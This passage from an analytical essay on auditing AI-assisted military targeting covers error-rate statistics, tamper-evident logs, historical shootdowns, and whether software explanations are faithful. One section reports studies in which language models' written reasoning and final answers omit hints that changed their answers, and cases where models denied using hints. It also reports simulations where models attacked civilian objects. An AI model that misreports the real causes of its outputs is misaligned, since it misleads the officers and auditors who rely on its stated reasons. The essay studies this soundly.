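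The most cautious approach drops independence altogether. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the reviewers' answers are then compatible with any error rate from zero to 100 percent, however many reviewers there are and however well they agree. To get anything narrower, someone has to test the reviewers on cases with known answers. If a reviewer catches at least a share *a* of the errors, clears at least a share *b* of the correct orders, and judges a share *w* of all orders wrong, the true rate lies between these bounds:

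```
(w + b − 1) / b   ≤   error rate   ≤   w / a
```

If a reviewer catches at least 60 percent of errors, clears at least 90 percent of correct orders and judges 15 percent of the army's orders wrong, the true error rate is between 5.6 and 25 percent. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on whether the reviewers are independent. It holds only if they are as accurate on the army's orders as on the test cases, and the test cases must include outdated entries for the range to cover that kind of error.

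### Two overlapping lists of errors

An auditor may have lists of confirmed errors from two organisations, neither of them complete. Suppose an army's own review found 40 wrong orders, a human rights group found 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The group found half of the errors that the army knew about. If it also found half of all errors, its 100 errors are half of 200. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

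```
40 × 100 / 20 = 200
```

The two lists together contain 120 different errors, and about 80 more are on neither, for an estimated total of about 200. If the army carried out 2,000 orders, the estimated error rate is 10 percent. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and researchers now use it to estimate deaths in war. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital lists, an online survey and social media obituaries. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injury between October 2023 and June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525, and concluded that the health ministry's figures were 41 percent too low. The study estimated only deaths, and estimating the error rate of orders would also require a judgment about each target.

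The two-list formula again assumes that the lists are independent. If the army learned of some errors by reading the group's reports, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. With an overlap of 32 instead of 20, the estimate falls from 200 to 125. If the two organisations worked mostly in different places, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too large. The problem is worse if both check each strike against the same database, because errors caused by outdated entries can't get onto either list, and the formula estimates only the number of errors that the database could have exposed.

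*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much the assumption matters, using data from the war in Kosovo. The data came from four lists with a combined 4,400 civilian deaths, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations. Assuming that two of the interview lists were independent of each other gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The same data gave 16,941 under an assumption that earlier researchers had used about how all four lists overlap. No test on the lists can establish that either assumption is true. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the first because the two organisations interviewed in similar places and made no effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. But when they assumed moderate dependence between the two lists, the estimate rose to 12,942. They say that nobody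 should publish an estimate when no such assumption can be justified.

Before applying the formula, someone has to decide which entries on the two lists refer to the same event. Common and complex names make this difficult, according to *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in Yemen. Missing a match shrinks the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. Strikes are also hard to match. In the field study in Iraq, the number of matches depended heavily on how far apart two entries could be and still count as the same strike.

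An entry on a list of errors may also turn out not to be an error, a problem that lists of the dead mostly don't have. If 20 of the human rights group's 100 entries were lawful targets and appeared on no other list, the correct estimate would be 40 × 80 / 20, or 160. An army that disputes the estimate should be able to point to the entries it considers false.

### Planted cases and silent runs

Reviewers who share a faulty database can't detect its faults by comparing their conclusions. An auditor can test them by planting cases with known answers. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. In a targeting staff, the auditor might insert 60 files on protected buildings, some with an old entry that lists a school as a barracks, and count how many the analysts approve as targets.

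If they approve nine, the review lets through about 15 percent of such false nominations, with an interval of roughly 8 to 26 percent. The field error rate also depends on how often real nominations are false, so the auditor needs other evidence to estimate it. For example, if later checks confirm that the analysts correctly rejected 170 real nominations as false, and the analysts catch 85 percent of false nominations, then there were about 200 false nominations in all and about 30 got through. If the army approved 600 nominations, its error rate is about 5 percent.

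The calculation holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Auditors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and analysts may learn to recognise an artificial file. Analysts who know that planted cases exist may also check more carefully. That is a good reason to keep planting them, but if the planting stops, the estimate will be too favourable. Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous, so the auditor would need a block that no approval can override. The auditor might prefer to use an exercise, where a mistake would not kill anyone, although people may behave differently in one.

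A silent run avoids this danger. The army feeds live data to the software and stores its nominations where the targeting staff can't see them, while the staff work as before. Auditors then draw a random sample of the stored nominations and find out what each target actually was. Many of the buildings will still be standing, so investigators can watch them for weeks, which they couldn't do after a strike. The sample also includes nominations that analysts would have rejected, so auditors can estimate how accurate the software is by itself.

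A silent run also allows the auditor to compare software with people using fewer checks. Suppose the staff nominated 300 buildings and the software 400, with 250 in common. A false nomination among those 250 counts equally against both. To learn which produced more false nominations, the auditor has to check only the 50 that only the staff chose and the 150 that only the software chose.

Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law. A silent run would supply part of that proof, but its results become outdated when the developers change the software. It also can't measure what happens when tired people see the software's suggestions and are inclined to accept them. Planted cases can measure this, so an army would ideally use both.

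### From the rate to one order

Suppose a thorough audit has established an error rate of 10 percent, and someone asks about one particular strike. Without any other information, the probability that the order was wrong is 10 percent. But the auditor can usually see something in the file, such as a database entry that nobody had updated for five years. In the sample of 200, 6 of the 20 wrong orders had such an entry (30 percent), and so did 9 of the 180 correct ones (5 percent). The warning sign is six times as common among errors. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an error by this ratio:

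```
odds before the sign:   1 to 9
odds after the sign:    1 × 6 to 9  =  6 to 9
probability of error:   6 / (6 + 9) =  40%
```

The counts give the same result, because 6 of the 15 orders with an old entry, or 40 percent, were wrong. For an order without an old entry, the probability of error falls from 10 to about 8 percent. But 15 orders is a very small sample, so the interval around the 40 percent estimate runs from about 20 to 64 percent.

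The auditor can multiply the odds again for a second warning sign only if the two signs are independent both among the errors and among the correct orders. If they are, and the second sign is three times as common among errors as among correct orders, the odds of an error become 18 to 9, and the probability rises to 67 percent. But if the second sign is a lack of recent photographs, it may occur together with the old entry because nobody has visited the site to photograph it or update its record. The auditor would then be counting the same evidence twice, as with two reviewers who share a database.

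The auditor should also choose the warning signs before looking at the strike in question. Anyone who studies a disastrous strike for long enough will find something unusual in the file, and may overestimate how often it accompanies an error. Chen and colleagues similarly say that researchers using their method must either list the candidate patterns of answers in advance or correct for having searched for a revealing one.

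Even the starting figure of 10 percent depends on which class of orders the auditor puts the strike in. The system's orders overall may have an error rate of 10 percent, but the strike may also belong to its night strikes, with a rate of 14 percent, and to the orders a second analyst reviewed, with a rate of 4 percent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This rules out some bad choices, but it gives no answer when two classes are equally narrow and have different rates. Narrower classes also contain fewer checked orders, and a class defined by every detail of a strike contains only that strike. If the auditor has checked only five reviewed night strikes on warehouses and found two wrong, the estimated rate is 40 percent, with an interval from 12 to 77 percent.

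Statisticians often compromise by moving the estimated rate for a small class towards the rate for all orders. The auditor might represent the overall rate by adding 20 hypothetical orders with two errors. The five strikes then become 25 orders with four errors, or 16 percent. Choosing 20 is a judgment, although data on how much the classes differ can inform it. The auditor should choose the classes and the number of added orders before anyone knows which strike will be in dispute, because an army under criticism will prefer the class with a 4 percent rate and its critics will prefer the one with 14 percent.

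No choice of class can identify which orders were wrong. If 75 of 1,000 orders have the old-entry warning sign and 40 percent of these are errors, about 30 of the 75 were wrong, but the calculation gives each order the same 40 percent chance of being one of them. That rate is a good reason to investigate these 75 first, but it is not a finding about any one order. The earlier puzzle about the rodeo spectator gives a reason not to treat even a 95 percent rate as such a finding.

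If an investigator visits the site and finds that the building was a school, the order was wrong in fact, whether the system's error rate is 1 percent or 40 percent. The rate might still affect whether the order was reasonable, but only if the people who gave the order knew the rate or could have found it out. An audit that estimates the rate a year later can't establish what they knew at the time.

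## Records needed to reconstruct an order

To find out what a staff knew when it gave an order, an auditor needs records made at the time. Memories change once people learn what a strike hit, and after several thousand strikes perhaps nobody will remember a particular one.

### What to keep

In an invented example, software nominates building 312 at 14:02 with a score of 81 out of 100. A minute later, the screen warns that the database entry for the building dates from 2016. A major approves the strike at 14:06, and the building turns out to be a clinic. An auditor would want these records:

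| Record | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Input data, with the date of each item | Whether images and entries were current, and whether several reports came from one source |
| Model version and settings | Whether the army had tested this version, and whether someone had lowered the threshold that day |
| Prompts and searches | Whether the operator asked an open question or asked for evidence against a building he already suspected |
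| Outputs and scores, including nominations that staff rejected | What the software proposed, and how often people overruled it |
| Warnings | Whether the system told the staff that the entry was old (one of the questions about the Minab strike) |
| The operator's screen | Whether the warning was in plain view or behind a menu |
| Edits | Whether a person changed the target or the wording afterward |
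| Approvals, with names and times | Who decided, and how long the file was open |

This list goes a little further than general advice on AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, the tools it called, their parameters, its outputs and their results. It also recommends keeping the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. An auditor should treat that reasoning as another output, because it may not show what caused the agent's answer.

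Most software already keeps logs, but engineers design them for fixing faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an ordinary log entry as loosely structured text written wherever a programmer chose, with no guarantee that the log is complete. If the database, the model and the approval screen each keep their own log, no single record contains the whole decision. For building 312, someone would have to match entries across three logs by their times, which would be reliable only if the clocks agreed. Requiring every step to be recorded in a fixed format under one order number avoids this problem.

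An approval record also needs to show the approver's legal authority, not just their name. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. Similarly, a click from the major's account proves only that the account could approve strikes, so the auditor also needs the document that gave a major the power to approve this one.

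### Replaying an order

With these records, an auditor can run the same model on the same data and see whether it nominates building 312 again. It may not, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce different reports. The developers may have updated the model since the strike, and the database may also have changed. If someone corrected the entry for building 312 the next day, the rerun will not nominate it, and the system will look more accurate than it was.

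Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, removes most of the variation between runs. Small differences in how processors order their arithmetic can still change a result, so it is safer to run the model many times. If it nominates the clinic in 97 of 100 runs, the original output was typical. If it does so in only three, the output was rare, but even that rate would be worrying in a system that screens thousands of buildings.

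The army can store every change to a database with its time instead of overwriting old entries. The auditor can then restore the database as it stood at 14:02.

The model is harder to preserve when a company supplies and updates it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that armed forces should be able to lock the version in use and return to an earlier one. It also warns that if they can see the model's behaviour only through the supplier's documents and interfaces, they may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or refused an answer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical problem. If the Maven Smart System stops using Claude, anyone who wants to replay an order from early 2026 will need a preserved copy of the version that was running then.

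Replaying an agent takes more care because it queries databases and calls other programs as it works. The replay must supply the answers the agent originally received and prevent it from sending anything to a live system. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents software that captures an agent's run in a portable package, re-executes it in one of four modes and compares it with other runs.

The stored output remains better evidence of what the major read than any rerun. A rerun is more useful for finding causes, because the auditor can change one input at a time. If the software almost always nominates building 312 with the old entry, and almost never does when the entry is changed to "clinic", the old entry explains the nomination. The major's decision cannot be rerun in this way, because the major now knows what the building was.

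### Tamper-evident logs

An army that has struck a clinic usually holds the log of the strike, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether someone has edited it. A tamper-evident log makes later editing detectable. For each entry, a computer calculates a digest, a short code derived from the entry's text. Each new entry includes the previous entry's digest, and the army regularly files the latest digest with an outside party, such as a court.

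A toy version needs only arithmetic. It takes one number from each entry and starts from a digest of zero:

```
new digest = remainder of (31 × previous digest + number in entry) ÷ 997
```

| Entry | Number | Original digest | Digest if someone changes 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02, software nominates building 312, score 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 14:03, screen warns that the entry dates from 2016 | 2016 | 539 | 548 |
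| 14:06, major approves the strike | 1406 | 169 | 448 |

At 14:07, the army sends the digest 169 to the court. A year later, someone changes the date in the warning to 2025 to make the major look careful. Recalculating the digests now gives 448, which doesn't match the court's number. If the army hadn't sent 169 to the court, the forger could have recalculated the whole chain and presented 448 as the original.

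The toy rule is too weak for real use because a forger who also changed the approval time to 11:27 would get 169 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers every character of the entry. Nobody has yet found two different texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

A matching digest proves that nobody has altered these entries since the army lodged the digest, but the entries may have been false when they were recorded. If the software logged the warning as displayed when the screen never showed it, the digest would still match. The log may also be incomplete, because the major may have decided during a phone call that no system recorded.

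*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging design for AI agents, has two further gaps. Someone who takes control of the machine can cut off the end of the log, and the shortened chain still looks valid. Detecting this requires copies stored elsewhere, and entries made since the last deposit are the most exposed. The owner can also keep two versions of the log that diverge and show each to a different auditor. An auditor can't detect this by checking one log, so the people who hold the digests have to compare them.

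### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. Crew members remembered an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. US defence officials at first gave the public much the same account, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*.

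The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data on tape, and the Navy sent the tapes under chain of custody to a laboratory in Virginia. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), analysts recovered the aircraft's second-by-second path, every button press by the console operators, and the readings on their displays. The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off, inside its air corridor, and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Data from a second US ship matched this.

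One operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, when his display would have shown it climbing. Three other crew members supported him, and the ship's report to headquarters after the shootdown also contradicted the tapes. Without the tapes, investigators would have had four witnesses who agreed with each other and no recording to check them against. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the four may not have reached their conclusion independently. Reviewers who share a database have the same weakness.

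The investigation also found that the large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude in real time. His adviser on air threats had the correct figure on his console but didn't check it. A log of the system's data would not have shown this without a record of what each screen displayed.

The F-14 label came from a military identification signal that one device picked up briefly, and the tapes did not show where that signal came from. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it plausible that the source was a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, but wrote that nobody could verify the source. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this explanation as fact.

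The tapes also could not show how much the false altitude reports mattered to the captain. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive. Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given what the captain had been told.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

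US Central Command's investigation blamed a failure in the Tornado's identification transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and US witnesses, found more causes. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also reports that the transponder had failed, probably through a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not display. It adds that the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. The Patriot computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its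 descent.

The failed transponder put this aircraft in danger. Because of the missing codes and the broad criteria, another aircraft with a failed transponder might have faced the same danger. Investigators could find these causes only because they could establish how the battery had been set up. Doing the same for an AI system requires a record of the model version and settings.

Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot missile brought down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Riggs (2004) wrote in *Blue On Blue* that an Army investigation had kept the circumstances secret. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The full report is classified, but the board wrote in its public summary that in such incidents "there is often insufficient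 data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It still identified some general weaknesses. For example, the Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the campaign involved some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles.

### Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes at its target. It can operate autonomously or manually (Connecticut Public, 2021), so anyone auditing an attack needs to know which mode the operators used. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". Many readers took this to be the first known attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

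The Panel's wording supports less than that. It attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so the sentence would be true even if piloted drones had carried out all of them. The next sentence states that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes how the weapons were set up, but it doesn't identify a particular strike or give a number of casualties. Aviation Week's *UN* traces the claim to a single confidential source named in a footnote. But the footnote follows a later sentence about electronic jamming, so it is unclear whether it covers the claim about autonomy.

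The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir says that autonomous attack is technically possible but that people control the navigation to the target. Even if they do, the drone might choose what to hit once it arrives.

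Witnesses to the Libya strike could not have told whether the drone was operating autonomously. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks like any other. Even examining a captured drone may not reveal all its capabilities. The best evidence would be a log of the selected mode, the state of the data link and the operator's last command. Because the drone destroys itself, that log would have to survive at the ground station, which the attacking side controls. No such log is public. ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) uses the Kargu-2 to illustrate a wider uncertainty about how precisely operators control the targeting decisions of such weapons.

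### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whose family said he was standing a few metres away. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

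*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, examined whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

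Both statements can be true if nobody recorded whether software had helped to find each target. But in that case "no indication" is almost worthless as evidence, because there would be none whether or not software was used. The internal investigation may not have looked for one. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

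The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has disclosed that it uses a standard marking for AI-generated intelligence products. If each strike file kept the markings of the products used for that strike, a spokesperson could look up whether AI had generated any of them. It is unclear whether the marking existed in February 2024.

The label alone would not establish that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been a lawful target with a bystander next to it, and the failure may have been in the check for civilians. An auditor would also need the video from before the strike and the times of the approvals.

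### Proposals for recorders

Several designs from 2026 would give AI systems something like an aircraft's flight recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that a flight recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A tamper-evident log written by the operator's own software is more like a logbook kept by the crew. The paper proposes pairing the log with hardware that the operator did not build. This hardware measures the software on the machine so that an independent party can check it. For building 312, this would help establish that the approved version of the targeting software had written the log, but it couldn't reveal that the database was wrong.

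*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on when a system confirms that it has safely stored the record of a decision. An army could hold each order until that confirmation arrives, so that a crash could not erase the record of a strike that went ahead. Crews defending themselves against missiles would not always have time to wait.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems, including drones and autonomous weapons, as legal objects tied to identified legal persons. An auditor would then know who was responsible for a system as well as what it did.

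There is little evidence that such recorders help investigators. The tests of *Agent Flight Recorder* used mostly synthetic workloads, plus five records of real runs by a programming agent. The people who built the recorder also wrote the questions for its simulated incidents, so the tests don't show how well outside investigators would do with a real incident.

Storage limits are unlikely to prevent armed forces from keeping full records of planned strikes. If each of the 2,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours of the Iran war needed 100 megabytes of images, text and screen recordings, the total would be 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Continuous video takes more space, but 100 drone feeds at 5 megabits per second would fill about 22 terabytes in four days, an ordinary amount for a data centre. Recovering the record from a small drone under jamming is harder, because the drone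 can neither transmit it nor return with it.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a complete record would expose informants, intercepted calls and the limits of the sensors. The outside party needs only the digests, though, which reveal nothing as long as each entry includes random characters to prevent guessing. When an auditor later asks for the log, *NovaFabric* allows the owner to remove secrets and sign a statement about the removal. But the intelligence behind a nomination is often both the most secret part of the file and the part the auditor most needs, so it should be shown to an auditor with a security clearance rather than redacted.

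An enemy who captures a recorder could learn how the system chooses its targets and how to avoid it. Encryption largely prevents this if the recorder can write entries but reading them requires a key kept at home. The army could also destroy the key, which *Agent Flight Recorder* calls cryptographic erasure. The paper notes that the master key for the period must be destroyed too, because anyone who holds it can recreate the keys for single entries. An army could use the same method to make the record of a bad strike unreadable. The digests would still prove that the record had existed, but its contents could be recovered only if someone outside the chain of command had a copy of the key.

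## What stated reasons and human approval can prove

The file on a strike may contain the software's reason for nominating the target and an officer's approval. Neither proves that the order was warranted, because both can look the same whether the target was a barracks or a school. An auditor can test the reason by rerunning the software, and can judge the approval by how the same reviewers handled many other nominations.

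### Importance maps

A stated reason is faithful if it names what caused the output, but a faithful reason can still be a bad one. If software nominates a clinic as a target because of a database entry from 2016, and its report cites that entry, the reason is faithful even though the nomination is wrong.

For image models, the usual explanation is a feature-importance map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the model's score. One way to make one is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how far the score falls. Suppose a model labels a vehicle a launcher with a score of 0.90. Covering the tube on its roof lowers the score to 0.35, covering the wheels lowers it to 0.88, and covering the road lowers it to 0.50. The tube mattered most, as it should, but the model also relied on the road, perhaps because most launchers in its training images stood on similar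 roads. An analyst who sees that the map is brightest over the tube may not go on to notice the road's effect.

Other methods calculate importance from the network's internal weights, and some produce maps that mostly trace the outlines in the picture. An auditor can check for this by running the method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the picture rather than what the network learned.

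Software that scores people or buildings from records can similarly assign each input a share of the score, but these shares become misleading when inputs overlap. Suppose the software nominates any building that either a database entry or an analyst's tag lists as military, and the analyst copied the tag from the entry. If an auditor removes either input alone, the software still nominates the building because of the other. This test would suggest that neither input mattered, even though nothing else caused the nomination.

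Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid that result by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. The entry contributes everything when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so the entry and the tag each get half the credit. This split is more accurate, but it still makes one piece of evidence look like two, and only a record of where the tag came from would show the duplication.

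### Removing an input to test a stated reason

Suppose a language model's report recommends striking a building because trucks come and go there at night. The building turns out to be a clinic. The auditor has the original file and a preserved copy of the model, and runs it 100 times under each of four conditions:

| Input | Nominations in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original file | 96 |
| Truck images replaced with images of an empty yard | 94 |
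| Database entry from 2016 removed | 12 |
| Both changes | 3 |

The difference between 96 and 94 could easily be chance, so the trucks made little or no difference to the original nomination. The model rarely nominates the building without the old entry, so the entry was the main cause, and the report didn't mention it. The trucks may have had a small effect of their own, since they seem to raise the count from 3 to 12 when the entry is absent.

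The auditor replaced the truck images instead of deleting them because a file without any images might be unlike anything the model had processed before, and that alone could change its output. The auditor should also read the reports from the reruns. If the model still nominates the building when the yard is empty, and the report now cites the building's high wall, the reports probably give whatever reason can be found in the file.

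This test identifies what caused the software's output, but not what persuaded the officer, who read about trucks. If he looked at the images himself and had good grounds to think the trucks were military, he may have acted reasonably, even though the trucks had almost no effect on the software's nomination.

### How often written reasoning names the cause

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on language models. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice exam questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that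 mentioned it, so the detail in a rationale is not evidence that it is faithful.

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model received 498 questions without a hint, and again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the 10,276 influenced runs for the five kinds of hint that added text, and excludes the sixth kind, which only reordered the options.

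| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |
| All five | 69.7% |

Rates for individual models ran from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

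These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of influential hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. Classifying the same runs a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the figure for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. Those runs would count as unfaithful even though the hint hadn't influenced the answer.

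Neither study tested targeting software, but military staff work includes inputs similar to the two hints that models acknowledged least often. Last year's target list is like an earlier answer, and a colonel's suspicion is like a professor's opinion. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If this pattern carries over to targeting, a model would seldom mention an outdated database entry, because the entry would look helpful.

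Which text the officer reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models' chains of thought mentioned an influential hint about 87.5 percent of the time, but their final answers did so only about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The gap isn't proof of concealment, because a short answer has to leave things out. But an officer who reads only the finished report will miss most of these mentions, and an auditor will miss them too unless the army has stored the chain of thought.

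Even the chain of thought may come after the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that measured activity inside models and found that some reach an answer early, then go on producing reasoning. Young credits Lanham and colleagues with a simple check, which is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the missing part to reach that answer.

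Asking the software to explain an output afterward provides even weaker evidence. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask for clarification of its outputs in plain English. The reply is a new output generated after the event. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used hints in a question to answer it but wrote that they had seen none.

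Chains of thought are still useful as leads. If the 2016 entry appears in one, the auditor knows what to remove in a rerun. Its absence is less informative. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the entry influenced the model. Suppose also that entries that influence the model appear in its chain of thought 35.5 percent of the time, and entries that had no effect never appear. If the 2016 entry doesn't appear, the chance that it influenced the model falls only from 50 to 39 percent.

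### The reported legal justifications in Maven

Military Times reported that Claude, working within the Maven Smart System, drafts "automated legal justifications for each strike". It gave no source for this, and other accounts are more cautious. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That version doesn't attribute the work to Claude or mention a written justification. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, writes only that the Pentagon is "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal.

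The public descriptions of Maven don't confirm any of these versions. According to CSIS, Palantir's unpublished documents describe language-model tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants, and searching policies on sharing intelligence with foreign partners. CSIS mentions no tool that justifies strikes, although the documents aren't presented as a complete list of capabilities. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes public demonstrations in which a chatbot suggests what kind of enemy unit an analyst is looking at and drafts options for a commander. The Pentagon, Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment for Reuters' March 2026 article *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

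Software that evaluates a strike before approval can stop it, whereas software that drafts a justification is given a target someone has already chosen and told to argue for it. It would be given the same instruction if the choice had been a mistake. The resulting text may be legally correct, but it isn't a record of why anyone chose the target. The same is true of a memo that a human lawyer writes to support a decision already made.

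An army could measure how well such justifications distinguish lawful nominations from unlawful ones by giving the model files on targets whose status is known. Suppose 90 percent of nominations are lawful, and the model writes a justification for 98 percent of the lawful ones and 90 percent of the unlawful ones. Then 90.7 percent of nominations with a justification are lawful, barely more than the 90 percent of all nominations. If the model instead declined to justify 70 percent of the unlawful nominations, the figure would be 96.7 percent.

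Some evidence suggests that a model's legal judgment needs testing. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three general-purpose models played states in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 such attacks per simulation and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47. These are older models, and they were choosing targets in a game, not reviewing them, so the results are weak evidence of how well Maven's current models would assess a strike.

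A drafted justification can still help an auditor, because it may contain checkable claims, such as the date of the latest image, and it shows what the approving officer had in front of him.

### Explanation or reliability

Some critics hold that an order nobody can explain cannot be lawful. The Responsible Statecraft article argues that the law of war assumes a human attacker who can state the factual basis for believing a target was a military objective. Without such a basis, on this view, nobody can properly weigh civilian harm against military advantage or hold an individual criminally responsible.

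This is a good argument for requiring reasons about the target, but it doesn't show that someone must be able to explain the software. Drone video of soldiers loading rockets at a building is a factual basis, even for an officer who knows nothing about neural networks. A score of 81 by itself is a reason to strike only if buildings with such scores are usually lawful targets.

Others hold that measured reliability is enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are right to prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. Human judgment is also opaque. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. Similarly, a sergeant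 who says that a man "moved like a fighter" may not know what caused his judgment.

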